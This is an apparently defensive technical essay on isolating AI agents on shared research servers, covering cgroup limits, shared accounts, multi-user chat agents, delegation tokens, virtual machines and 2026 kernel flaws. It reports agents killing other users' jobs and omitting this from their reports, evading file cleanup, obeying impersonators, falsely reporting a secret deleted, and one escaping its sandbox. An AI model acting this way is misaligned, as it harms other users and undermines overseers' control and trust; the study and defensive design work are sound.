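Anthropic doesn't explain which accounts the agents used in these two cases. But the early Mythos version could end other people's evaluations only because something gave it permission to. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) defines *P* as the set of actions an agent has permission to take and *D* as the set of actions somebody has delegated to it. A violation is an action that changes something and is in *P* but not in *D*. The paper detects violations by comparing the agents' logs with a written record of who owns which task. Most clusters have no such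 record beyond the name of the account that submitted the job.

Li points out in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) that prompt injection exploits the same gap, because the scheduler accepts any command that is valid for the user's account.

Auto mode has a rule against changing jobs the agent didn't create. But in the version Anthropic described in March, the reviewing model didn't see the output of the agent's commands. If the agent used a job number that the user hadn't given, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had found it in the queue or made it up.

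### Limits on each account

On a server without a scheduler, control groups, or *cgroups*, are the main defence against an agent that takes too much processor time or memory. A cgroup is a set of processes whose combined use of resources the Linux kernel can limit. Most current Linux systems already put everything a logged-in user starts into one cgroup, so an administrator can set limits for all users in a single file:

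```
# /etc/systemd/system/user-.slice.d/50-limits.conf
[Slice]
CPUQuota=200%
MemoryHigh=4G
MemoryMax=6G
TasksMax=500
```

The first limit gives each user the equivalent of two processor threads. The last allows each user 500 processes and threads at once, so a faulty script that keeps starting copies of itself uses up only its owner's allowance. `MemoryHigh` is a soft limit, above which the kernel slows the user's processes and tries to recover memory from them. `MemoryMax` is a hard limit, and the kernel starts killing the user's processes if it can't keep memory usage below it.

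Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing site, sets a soft memory limit of 4 GB per user on the login node of its GPU cluster. One user's Claude Code session reached 4.23 GB and stalled. The machine's load average, a rough measure of how many processes are running or waiting, rose to 40.85 on 32 processor threads. However, Linux counts stalled processes in this figure, and Discoverer says that throttling one user doesn't directly slow other users' processes. The soft limit leaves the user enough memory to log in again and stop the agent.

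A memory limit that protects Ben may still cause problems for Ana. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured coding agents on 144 software tasks. The agent program used about 185 MB of memory, but running tests or installing packages typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. Reserving the peak for every agent would leave most of the memory idle, while a hard limit near the average would kill the agent during a test run and lose its accumulated context. A soft limit with a higher hard limit, as in the file above, is a reasonable compromise for a small server. On a cluster, Slurm can also put each job in a cgroup with the memory and cores it requested.

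Disk space needs its own limit. HMS RC, the computing group at Harvard Medical School, allows each user of one of its clusters 25 TiB or 2.5 million files of temporary storage. The file limit is useful for agents, which can create tens of thousands of small files without filling much space. Many laboratories instead have one quota for the whole group, so Ana's agent can use up the space and leave Ben unable to save his results.

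Administrators can also limit how many jobs each account may queue or run. Many schedulers lower the priority of groups that have recently used a lot of computing time, which may affect Ben too if he and Ana belong to the same group.

Agents sometimes work around these controls. At Harvard, some agents updated the timestamps on large numbers of files to keep an automatic cleanup from deleting them. Others ran production work in the part of the cluster meant for short tests.

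### Shared accounts and administrator roles

All of these limits depend on accounts. If a laboratory runs everyone's jobs through a service account called `lab`, the scheduler treats the whole group as one user. The queue might look like this:

```
JOBID  USER  NAME          TIME
70412  lab   assay-fit     0:12:40
70418  lab   assay-fit-2   1-17:37:05
```

Ana submitted the first job and Ben the second, which has been running for almost two days. The list doesn't show who submitted each job. If Ana asks her agent to cancel her job and it picks Ben's, 70418, Slurm will allow it because `lab` owns both. The command `scancel --user=lab` would cancel every job the group is running.

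On a single server, `pkill -f train.py` ends every process that has `train.py` in its command line and that the account has permission to stop. Under `ana-ai`, this affects only the agent's own processes. Under `lab`, it also affects Ben's, and as root it affects everyone's. Sessions under a shared account also share a cgroup, so if an agent under `lab` goes over the memory limit, the kernel slows down all `lab` sessions on that machine, possibly including the one Ben is using to try to stop the agent.

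A user with an administrator role in the scheduler can interfere with other people's jobs without root. In Slurm, operators can cancel anyone's jobs, and account coordinators can cancel the jobs of everyone in their group. Laboratories sometimes make a senior member the coordinator, and an agent that runs as that person has the same power. Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* tells users never to run agents with elevated privileges.

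*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with this kind of authority. In each of 268 cases, a program was already using something the agent needed, such as a GPU, a network port or a lock on a file. The agent had enough privilege to stop the program, but nobody had told it whether it was allowed to. Across 17 models, 44.5% of runs ended with the agent's task complete and the earlier task broken. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 25.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max the highest, at 61.2%.

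In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job and found that Ben's language-model server was using the GPU. It killed the server and reported only that training was running, so Ben would have had to find out for himself why his server had stopped. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that the researchers audited, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

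Telling the agent that it was in a shared container and should avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate only to 38.2%. The researchers built every case around a conflict, so these figures don't measure how often agents break things in ordinary use, but they do show why an agent shouldn't have the authority to do so. If the server had run under Ben's account and the agent under `ana-ai` without root, the kernel would have blocked the agent from stopping the server.

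Laboratories usually create a shared account, such as `lab`, so that everyone can reach the same data. A Unix group provides the same access while each job and process still belongs to the account that started it. If an automated pipeline needs a service account, agents can submit work to the pipeline without being able to log in as `lab`.

### Where clusters let agents run

Computing centres' rules for agents on shared machines vary widely. The strictest covered here are in the University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*. Arizona bans any workflow in which an agent keeps acting without a person's approval until it reaches a goal. One of its examples is an agent that changes code, runs it, checks the result and repeats, which is how agents normally fix failing tests.

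Purdue RCAC describes its approach as engagement, "not prohibition", and explains how to install an agent on a login node. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* asks people to keep the agent's activity there light. NERSC, a computing centre of the US Department of Energy, also lets people start agents on login nodes. The rules compare as follows:

| Cluster or centre | Agent on a login node | Other conditions |
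|---|---|---|
| MIT CSAIL | No; a script kills agents on the Slurm login nodes | Allowed on a compute node through Slurm |
| Clemson University | No | Allowed inside a compute job |
| CWRU | No | Long builds belong on compute nodes |
| Discoverer | Tolerated, without support | Discouraged in compute jobs too |
| Aalto University | Yes, on a separate login server | Staff may stop agents without notice |
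| LUMI | Yes | Staff may stop disruptive processes |
| Harvard FASRC | Yes, in limited numbers | Users must monitor their agents |
| NSF NCAR | Light use | No automatic approval of commands |
| Purdue RCAC | Light use | Confirmation before destructive actions |
| NERSC | Yes, for small programs | No long or heavy jobs on the login node |
| University of Arizona | No heavy use | A person approves consequential actions |

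USC's clusters also allow agents on login nodes for light work.

Discoverer discourages running agents in compute jobs because most projects there can't run a job for more than two hours, and the compute nodes' expensive GPUs would go unused while an agent sat idle. CSAIL has CPU-only nodes for agents, so its different rule makes sense.

The centres also disagree about running the agent on a laptop. CSAIL recommends this in almost every case, with the agent connecting to the cluster only to submit jobs. This keeps file indexing and memory use off shared machines. NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* warns that an agent that reaches the cluster from a laptop with ordinary SSH commands can't be told apart from the user, so NERSC's safeguards for agents don't apply to it. NERSC prefers a desktop app that runs the agent on the login node.

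Whether it is better to run an agent on the cluster or on a laptop depends on what protects the cluster. If the cluster relies on accounts, cgroups and the scheduler, those limits apply wherever the agent runs, and running the agent on a laptop reduces the load on other users. If the cluster relies on rules inside the agent program, those rules may no longer apply when the agent moves to a laptop.

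Arizona's ban avoids that problem in principle, but Zheng and colleagues argue that bans are hard to enforce because agents use the same shell, files and scheduler as people. Requiring approval is also weak protection against dangerous commands, given how rarely people refused them in Anthropic's experiment. But it does slow the agent down, and that may be enough to protect the file server, since even someone who approves every command without reading it can't approve thousands of searches an hour.

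## One agent taking instructions from several people

In the setups described so far, each agent works for one person, even when many people share the machine. Teams also share the agent itself, usually by putting it in a chat channel where anyone can give it a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent of this kind for Slack as one of the main ways Anthropic's staff get work done. A shared agent remembers what people in the channel have told it, so Ben doesn't have to repeat what Ana explained yesterday, but it acts with the same permissions no matter who gives it a task.

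### How a request loses its sender

Suppose Ana's laboratory runs a shared agent under the account `labbot`, which belongs to the group `assay` so that the agent can read `/srv/assay`. Ben, who is in the chat channel but not in the group, asks for the average of the measurements in `results.csv`.

1. The chat service passes Ben's message to the harness, along with his user ID.
2. The harness adds the message to the prompt as text, perhaps with Ben's name in front.
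3. The model replies with a command that reads `/srv/assay/results.csv`.
4. The harness runs the command under `labbot`.
5. The kernel compares `labbot`'s groups with the file's permissions and allows the read.
6. The agent posts the average in the channel.

If Ben had tried to open the file himself, the kernel would have denied him access. The agent has become a confused deputy by using authority on Ben's behalf that he doesn't have. Ben may not know that the file is restricted. The kernel can't prevent this because, by step 5, Ben's identity exists only in the prompt and the harness's records.

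The model has no reliable way to tell people apart either. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the model interfaces tested had distinct roles for several users, so the researchers had to combine everyone's messages into one user's text, with a name beside each.

Giving each person a separate conversation with the agent helps privacy, but everyone who can message the agent can still use the same permissions through it, according to the documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat, email, files and a shell. As with any shared login, the machine's audit records don't show which person was behind an action, so the harness has to log each sender's ID.

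Surapani and colleagues argue that each time an agent calls a tool, the system should check whether the right person has authorised that particular action. A valid credential can't show this.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people other than an agent's owner give it instructions. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

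Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, unrestricted shell access and, in some cases, sudo. It could also change the files that held its memory and instructions. Each agent had one owner, who controlled its set-up, but other researchers could also reach it through Discord or by email.

One researcher emailed Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After she pressed it and twice approved a drastic alternative, it reset its own mail setup. Ash lost access to the account, and its owner had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website.

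Other agents obeyed non-owners in more ordinary ways. Doug and Mira listed directories, transferred files and ran other commands for a researcher who gave no clear reason for the requests. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused to disclose an identity number directly but handed over the whole email that contained it.

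Non-owners could also use up an owner's resources. Doug and Mira agreed to remember every conversation with one researcher, and their memory files about her grew with each exchange. She then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, which put the mail server out of service. The agents hadn't warned their owner about the growing load. In another test, Ash and Flux followed an instruction to keep answering each other and were still doing so after nine days.

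In the most serious case, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner by copying the owner's display name. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match and refused to cooperate. In a new private conversation, Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and instruction files, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

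### Where the agents held firm

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that largely failed. An agent refused to pass disguised instructions to other agents and ignored more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. A request to forge the sender of an email failed even after the researcher explained that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to alter a bank account number in the stored emails, although it shared storage with the mail server.

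A researcher asked Doug and Mira each to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later discussed the requests in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira about the pattern, and Mira promised to stop accepting such requests from the researcher.

Both agents also rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said his chat account had been stolen. They checked the claim by asking that same account. The answer was correct this time, but a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer.

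In many of these cases, the agents seem to have judged requests more by whether they looked harmful than by whether the person was entitled to make them. Jarvis treated reading somebody's email as routine and altering it as wrong, though the researcher had no right to do either. Judging requests this way works poorly in a laboratory, where an agent can normally read an unpublished draft if its author asks but would breach confidence by reading it at somebody else's request. Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves and who else its actions may affect.

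The study can't show how often any of this happens. It was meant to find failures, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible, so the researchers didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. The tools were also unreliable. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and Ash might not have reset its mail if it had been able to delete a message. Newer models have since replaced both models in the study.

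Running an agent on a separate machine limits which files it can reach, but doesn't determine whose instructions it follows. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' own computers, and the study reports no damage there, even though some agents had sudo. But the owners still lost files and mail set-ups inside the virtual machines, and the agents caused harm outside them through their accounts on other services. Ash removed researchers from a Discord server because of a rules document that a non-owner could edit. In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner got it to email a fabricated accusation to its contacts.

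### Newer models as gatekeepers

Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models, some of them much newer, in simulated workplaces. In one set of tests, the model controlled a resource, such as a salary database, that only certain people were allowed to see. Some people without access tried to get it by falsely claiming to have permission, pressuring the model or using role-play.

The privacy score measures how well a model withheld information from people who shouldn't have it. The utility score measures how well it served those who should. Both are out of 100:

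| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.6 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protected almost all private information, but partly by withholding it from people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 by the tenth round, so a short trial would have made it look safer than it was. The average privacy score can also hide how many conversations contain a leak. In a closer analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 78 for privacy and disclosed something to an unauthorised person in 36.3% of conversations.

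The newer models control access better than many older ones, and GLM-5.3 did well on both measures. But file permissions already control who can read `results.csv`, and they don't become less reliable after ten rounds of pressure. A team can use them only if the system can identify the requester to the kernel.

### Verifying the requester

The easiest improvement is for the harness to check the sender's permanent user ID against a list before the model sees a message. This would have stopped the impersonation of Ash, because changing a display name doesn't change the ID. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions, which also helps, but a sender could still talk the model into ignoring it, which can't happen with a check in the harness.

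According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), an organisation that uses Claude Tag can require people to log in to their Claude accounts and can restrict who may use the agent. Claude Tag then treats messages from anyone else in a thread as untrusted. By default, Anthropic also disables the agent in any channel that includes a guest from outside the workspace.

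These checks let the team keep almost all of its shared memory, but they only control who may talk to the agent. Ben would be on `labbot`'s list, so he would still get the average from a file he can't open.

The harness could also tell the model what each person is allowed to do. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tried something similar in tests where people gave conflicting instructions. They gave four models a registry of authenticated identities, roles and levels of authority, along with a procedure for settling conflicts. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.5% for Qwen3-30B but fell from 73.7% to 68.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other two models showed no clear change. All four models are fairly old, and the tests didn't involve file access, but the results give little reason to leave enforcement to the model.

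A verified ID also doesn't help if somebody has stolen the account, or if the instruction comes from a README that the agent reads while working for Ana.

### Using the requester's own rights

A stronger arrangement is to run each person's requests under a different account. Ana and Ben would each have an agent account, `ana-ai` and `ben-ai`, with no more access than they have themselves. The harness would run under a third account, `agentd`, with this sudoers rule:

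```
agentd labserver = (ana-ai, ben-ai) NOPASSWD: ALL
```

When Ben asks about the results, the harness looks up his chat ID and runs the model's command as `ben-ai`:

```
sudo -u ben-ai -- cat /srv/assay/results.csv
```

The kernel now denies access because `ben-ai` isn't in the group `assay`. This works only if the harness chooses the account and never runs the model's commands as `agentd`. Otherwise the model could switch to `ana-ai` while working for Ben.

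Online services need an equivalent. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates Ben looks exactly like Ben to the service. With delegation, the access token names both of them:

```
{
  "sub": "ben",
  "act": { "sub": "labbot" },
  "scope": "issues:read"
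}
```

Here `sub` identifies the person, `act` identifies the agent, and `scope` gives the permission. The service can apply Ben's rights, restrict the agent further and record both names.

Tenable notes that Slack's own GitHub integration uses each person's credentials. Claude Tag does the same in direct messages from people who have connected their Claude accounts, but in a shared channel it does not link the person asking to that person's permissions in the connected service. In July 2026, Tenable reported that Anthropic planned to add user-level checks. South found in October 2025 that no popular protocol supported agents that serve a group.

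The agent's shared memory is harder to handle than file access. Suppose Ana asks about `results.csv` in the morning and the agent reads the file using the `ana-ai` account. If Ben asks the same question in the afternoon, the agent can answer from the conversation without opening the file, so the kernel never checks permissions for Ben's request.

*Harness-MU* (2026) proposes a permission function, Auth(*u*, *s*), which is 1 if user *u* may access item *s* and 0 if not, and a separate view of the context for each user. Ben's view would leave out what the agent learned from `results.csv`. Separating the views this way requires a permission label on everything the agent remembers. A summary of five documents would need the restrictions of all five. People would also get different answers to the same question.

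A reply in a channel has more than one reader, so checking the requester isn't enough. For a channel with members *M*, the agent can safely post only what every member may see:

*S*(*M*) = {*s* : Auth(*u*, *s*) = 1 for every *u* in *M*}

If Ana can read the `assay` and `genomics` data, and Ben can read `genomics` and `imaging`, the agent can discuss only `genomics` with both of them. Adding another person to the conversation can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The agent has to reply privately about anything else.

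Joint tasks are also difficult for a system based on personal rights. According to Anthropic, anyone in a Claude Tag channel can continue a thread's work by replying to it. If Ben adds a request to a task that Ana started, the system has to determine whose rights apply. It could use only the rights they both have, but the task may then stall. Long jobs may also stall if someone's temporary credentials expire overnight and the agent can't renew them.

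### One agent for each person

The laboratory could avoid most of these decisions by giving each person an agent that accepts instructions only from them. Ana's agent would run as `ana-ai` and Ben's as `ben-ai`, with separate memories. Prompt injection would remain a risk, but Ben could no longer use Ana's access just by asking her agent.

Models also seem to work better with one person. Yang, Zhu and colleagues had four models arrange meetings by talking either to all the participants or to a single organiser. With the same participants and constraints, the success rate was 15 to 32 percentage points higher with the organiser. In the access tests, all four models also served authorised people better when nobody else was in the conversation.

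Models weren't always more discreet when talking to only one person. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when authorised users were present, but it leaked information in 32% of its conversations alone with an attacker. A personal agent is therefore safer mainly because it holds nobody else's information, and it should still reject messages from other people.

Giving each person a separate agent loses the shared context that made the team want one agent in the first place. Ana has to write down what she has told her agent if Ben's agent needs to know it, and Ben can't simply take over her half-finished task when she goes home. A file of project notes that all the agents can read restores some of this context. People can also read and correct the notes, which is harder with an agent's private memory. But each agent then reads text that somebody else wrote, so an instruction hidden in the notes could reach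 all of them.

### Separate agents for separate levels of trust

Claude Tag gives each channel its own agent. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) contrasts this with an assistant for one person, which can use that person's accounts. The channel's agent has its own identity, and an administrator decides which services and code repositories it can reach from that channel.

Each thread runs in a sandbox that contains no credentials, according to Anthropic. When the agent contacts an outside service, a proxy adds the credential if the request matches a rule and blocks the request if it doesn't. This keeps the agent from revealing a stored credential, but anyone in the channel can still ask it to use the access the credential provides.

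Channel membership has therefore become a permission. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* warns that anyone who joins a public channel gets the access attached to it. Administrators can also grant access to every channel whose name matches a pattern, so anyone who can rename a channel can give it that access. Tenable notes that for some services, such as Google Drive, the agent uses the credentials of the administrator who connected the service. That could give a small project's channel far more access than it needs.

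The arrangement also restricts people who have more access than the rest of the channel. Ana can't use her own rights through the shared agent, so she won't accidentally have it post the contents of a confidential file that only she can read where Ben can see them.

A team keeps most of its shared memory in notes that belong to individual channels. Agents throughout the workspace can read notes saved from public channels. An agent in a private channel can read those notes too, but it saves new ones only to that channel's store. This helps keep private information from spreading, although a misleading instruction in a public note might still reach an agent with more access.

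*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a way to look for such paths. It treats one agent as able to influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages count as influence in both directions because even a reply can contain instructions. If the possible effect exceeds a threshold the organisation has chosen, the analysis adds the second agent's permitted actions to what the first could potentially do, then repeats this for the next agent in the chain. The method is deliberately cautious and identifies combinations that deserve attention, without estimating how likely they are to cause harm. Something similar happened in *Agents of Chaos*, where Ash, unprompted, sent another agent a link to the rules document that a non-owner could edit.

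Ana's laboratory could sensibly combine a team agent that can read only what everyone in the channel may read with personal agents for everything else. An administrator would remove `labbot` from the group `assay`, and Ana would ask `ana-ai` about `results.csv` in private. The team agent could then help with the assay project only as far as Ana was willing to describe it in the channel, where Ben would also read the description.

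## A separate machine for each agent or team

When people with different access share a machine or an agent, somebody has to decide which files each person may reach through which account. Instance-level separation replaces most of those decisions with one decision about who should share an instance. Each instance is a running system, such as a container, a virtual machine or a physical computer, shared only by people who trust each other, and nobody tries to keep them or their agents apart inside it.

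### One trust boundary per gateway

*Agents of Chaos* ran its agents on OpenClaw, whose central process, the gateway, receives messages, holds credentials and passes on commands. OpenClaw's published trust model supports one trust boundary per gateway, either a single person or a team whose members trust each other. It recommends a separate operating-system user, host or rented server for each boundary, and doesn't support a gateway shared by people who distrust each other.

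Very little separates users inside a gateway. By default, commands run on the host without approval prompts, and any agent outside a sandbox can read and search every other agent's sessions, including other people's transcripts. A session ID routes a message to a session but doesn't prove that the sender may use it. OpenClaw calls its approval prompts and team roles guardrails, and it doesn't accept vulnerability reports that assume hostile users on one shared host.

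This guarantee is limited, but an administrator can rely on it when planning. Two rival research groups shouldn't share a gateway just because it has a role setting.

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* recommends giving each group its own "cell", a complete copy of OpenClaw in a container with its own files, credentials, chat accounts and network. According to OpenClaw's *Fleet*, an administrator can create a cell with a single command, such as `openclaw fleet create genomics`, though the feature is still experimental. A hardened container is meant for groups that trust whoever runs the host. OpenClaw suggests stronger isolation for riskier work, and separately administered virtual machines or physical hosts for groups that don't trust the same operator.

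The host's administrator and any agent with full sudo on the host can read a cell's data, look up its tokens and replace its software. A machine that hosts other people's instances should therefore run no agents outside those instances.

Even people who trust each other may want separate accounts on the instance they share, because the agents in ClashBench often stopped other programs to finish their own tasks.

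### From containers to separate hardware

A container is a group of ordinary processes with its own file tree, process list and network, but it shares a kernel with everything else on the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor confines it to the memory and devices assigned to it. An agent that compromises this kernel controls only its own virtual machine. To reach the host, it would also need a flaw in the hypervisor or in whatever connects the virtual machine to the host.

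gVisor is in between. It acts as the container's kernel and handles the container's requests before they reach the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare set-up, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. The network delay hardly matters when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. The slower reads didn't matter much for those agents either, but they would for an analysis that reads a large dataset from start to finish.

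Virtual machines used to be slow to start. In jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021), a developer wanted to start one whenever somebody clicked on a puzzle. A rented cloud machine took about a minute to start, the hypervisor QEMU took at least 20 seconds, and Amazon's Firecracker took less than a second. Firecracker runs *microVMs*, small virtual machines with only a few simulated devices. Under its specification, the first program in the new system must start at most 125 milliseconds after the start command. That is fast enough for *Tracekit Box* to give every job its own virtual machine.

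*What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, by the hosting company Fly.io, puts the basic memory use of a conventional virtual machine at hundreds of megabytes. Firecracker itself needs less than 5 MB per machine, plus whatever the system inside uses.

| Form | What tenants still share | Start-up | Extra memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel and hardware | Usually under a second | Very little | Nothing on an existing server |
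| Container with gVisor | Hardware, and the kernel behind gVisor | Usually about a second | A little | Nothing, but slower file access |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor and hardware | Under a second | A small kernel and a few megabytes | Memory on an existing server |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | Seconds to a minute | Hundreds of megabytes | Memory, or monthly rent in a cloud |
| Separate computer | Network and any shared storage | Minutes, if it is off | A whole machine's | Purchase, power and upkeep |

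*Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are too heavy for a single Python command that takes 50 milliseconds, and proposes a lighter sandbox that starts in under 10 milliseconds. This is a fair point if every command gets a new instance, but an agent that works on a project for an afternoon needs to start its machine only once.

### Two kernel flaws in spring 2026

On 29 April 2026, the security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that let any ordinary account on an affected Linux system become root. It had been in the kernel since 2017. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, Theori's demonstration program worked unchanged on versions of Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE.

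Theori had reported the flaw on 23 March, and kernel developers fixed it on 1 April, but major distributions began shipping the fix only after the disclosure. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are using (The Hacker News, 2026).

The researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, a pair of related flaws with the same effect, on 7 May. No patch existed yet because news of the flaws had got out early. Kim obtained root on every major distribution he tested. AlmaLinux released fixed kernels the next day. One of Ubuntu's updates, *USN-8388-1* (2026), came out on 4 June, four weeks after the disclosure. In the meantime, administrators could turn off the affected parts of the kernel, but the equivalent workaround for Copy Fail did not protect against Dirty Frag.

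Both flaws now have fixes. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) lists corrected kernels for the affected Ubuntu releases, which are all older than 26.04. InfoQ reported that Dirty Frag affected releases as far back as Ubuntu 14.04, but the table in Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) lists 14.04 and 16.04 as unaffected.

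Until the laboratory's server had those updates, denying `ana-ai` sudo offered little protection against hostile code. A malicious package that the agent installed under its own account could have gained root access and read Ben's files. Containers were doubtful protection too, because Ubuntu warned that both flaws might help a program escape from one, although nobody had published a way to do it at the time. Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd, quoted by InfoQ, counted containers that run an AI agent's commands among the most exposed systems and recommended microVMs or gVisor for untrusted code. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) gave priority to patching shared Linux machines and container hosts.

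In a virtual machine that only Ana's agent uses, either flaw would have let the agent become root inside that machine. If it already had sudo there, it would have gained nothing.

Separate machines also make it easier to install the fix, which takes effect only after a restart. On a shared server, a restart ends everyone's jobs, so an administrator may have to choose between leaving a known flaw unpatched for days and ending Ben's computation. Ana can restart her own virtual machine whenever it suits her. The host also needs the update, but its administrator can move or pause some virtual machines first.

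More flaws of this kind are likely. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine from 2026, all with public demonstration code and a patch, and marks two as actively exploited. Theori found Copy Fail with an AI tool after about an hour of scanning.

One of the nine, Januscape, affects virtual machines themselves. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, explains that somebody with root inside a virtual machine could crash the host, and mentions reports of a full takeover. It affects Intel and AMD hosts that use KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, and allow *nested virtualization*, which lets a virtual machine run others inside it. An administrator can check the setting on the host:

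```
grep . /sys/module/kvm_{amd,intel}/parameters/nested
```

A result of `0` or `N` means the feature is off. Most agents don't need it, so turning it off is a precaution with little downside, even on a patched host.

An agent may also try to escape on its own. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites an OpenAI agent system that found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, left its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A virtual machine makes this harder, but the protection it gives also depends on the network and services the agent can reach from inside.

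### Full sudo in a disposable machine

On the laboratory's server, an administrator had to write a script and a narrow sudo rule so that `ana-ai` could install one library. In its own virtual machine, the agent can run `sudo apt-get install libhdf5-dev` itself. If the installation breaks something, only Ana's project is affected, and she can discard the machine.

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each coding agent in a microVM, works this way. The agent has sudo, and Docker's *Isolation layers* states that the hypervisor provides the isolation, not the permissions inside the machine. Ana could create a sandbox, start the agent and later delete everything with three commands:

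```
sbx create --name assay --clone claude /srv/assay
sbx run --name assay
sbx rm assay
```

The `--clone` option gives the agent its own copy of the repository inside the machine. A contributor to Docker's blog recalls first thinking that root for untrusted code "had to be wrong", then deciding the design was right.

The case for full sudo is strong here because no other tenant has files on the machine that narrower rules would protect. Approval prompts for local commands are mostly unnecessary too. In Ubuntu's *How to use workshops with AI agents*, two agents run without these prompts in one container, each in its own worktree. However, that container shares the host's kernel, and the agents work on a project directory that belongs to the host, so a bad deletion there still removes the person's files.

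Full sudo is reasonable only if the machine is disposable. Guillemot's development machine had no other users either, but losing its contents was still serious. Ana should regularly copy finished work and the agent's session log out of the instance. A Docker sandbox keeps its packages and files through restarts until someone removes it. A sandbox that has been kept for a year because nobody dares to remove it needs backups, as any server does.

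### What connects the machines again

A new virtual machine can reach almost nothing outside itself, so people add files, keys and accounts until the agent can work. Each addition can restore access that the separate machine was supposed to remove.

| What Ana adds | What the agent can then reach | A narrower choice |
|---|---|---|
| Her home directory, with write access | Every file and key in it | One project directory, or a copy |
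| The host's Docker socket | The host, with root's authority | A Docker service inside the machine |
| Her SSH key | Every server and repository that accepts it | A key made for this agent |
| An account-wide cloud token | Everything in the cloud account | A token for one project |

A mounted directory is the same directory on the host and in the agent's machine. If Ana mounts `/home/ana` and the agent deletes its contents, they are gone from the host as well. With Docker Sandboxes, Ana can share her whole home directory by accident if she starts the agent from there, because `sbx run` shares the current directory by default.

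Even if Ana shares only a project directory with the agent, she may use her own account to run something it has changed there, such as a Makefile or an editor's task settings. Docker advises people to treat files from a sandbox like a stranger's contribution and read them before running anything. Making the directory read-only prevents the agent from changing files, but it can still read a password that Ana keeps in a `.env` file there.

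On the shared server, an agent with full sudo could impersonate Ben to the file server. An agent in its own virtual machine could do the same over network storage by creating an account with Ben's user ID. It could also remount a read-only directory as writable if the file server permits writing. An administrator should therefore give the virtual machine access to only the project's directory and set any read-only restriction on the file server.

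The Docker socket is the file through which programs send requests to Docker's background service. People mount it into a container so that an agent can build and run other containers. Mounting it gives the agent much the same power as membership in the `docker` group. Docker Sandboxes avoid this by running a separate Docker service inside each virtual machine.

Docker Sandboxes forward the host's SSH agent into the sandbox by default. An SSH agent is a program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds a person's private keys and uses them on request. Ana's keys stay on the host, but any process inside the sandbox can use them to log in wherever she can.

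Agents on separate instances can also affect each other through shared instructions. Several Docker sandboxes can use one folder of skills, and if one sandbox has write access, its agent can change instructions that another agent will follow. Docker says this puts the participating sandboxes in the same trust boundary.

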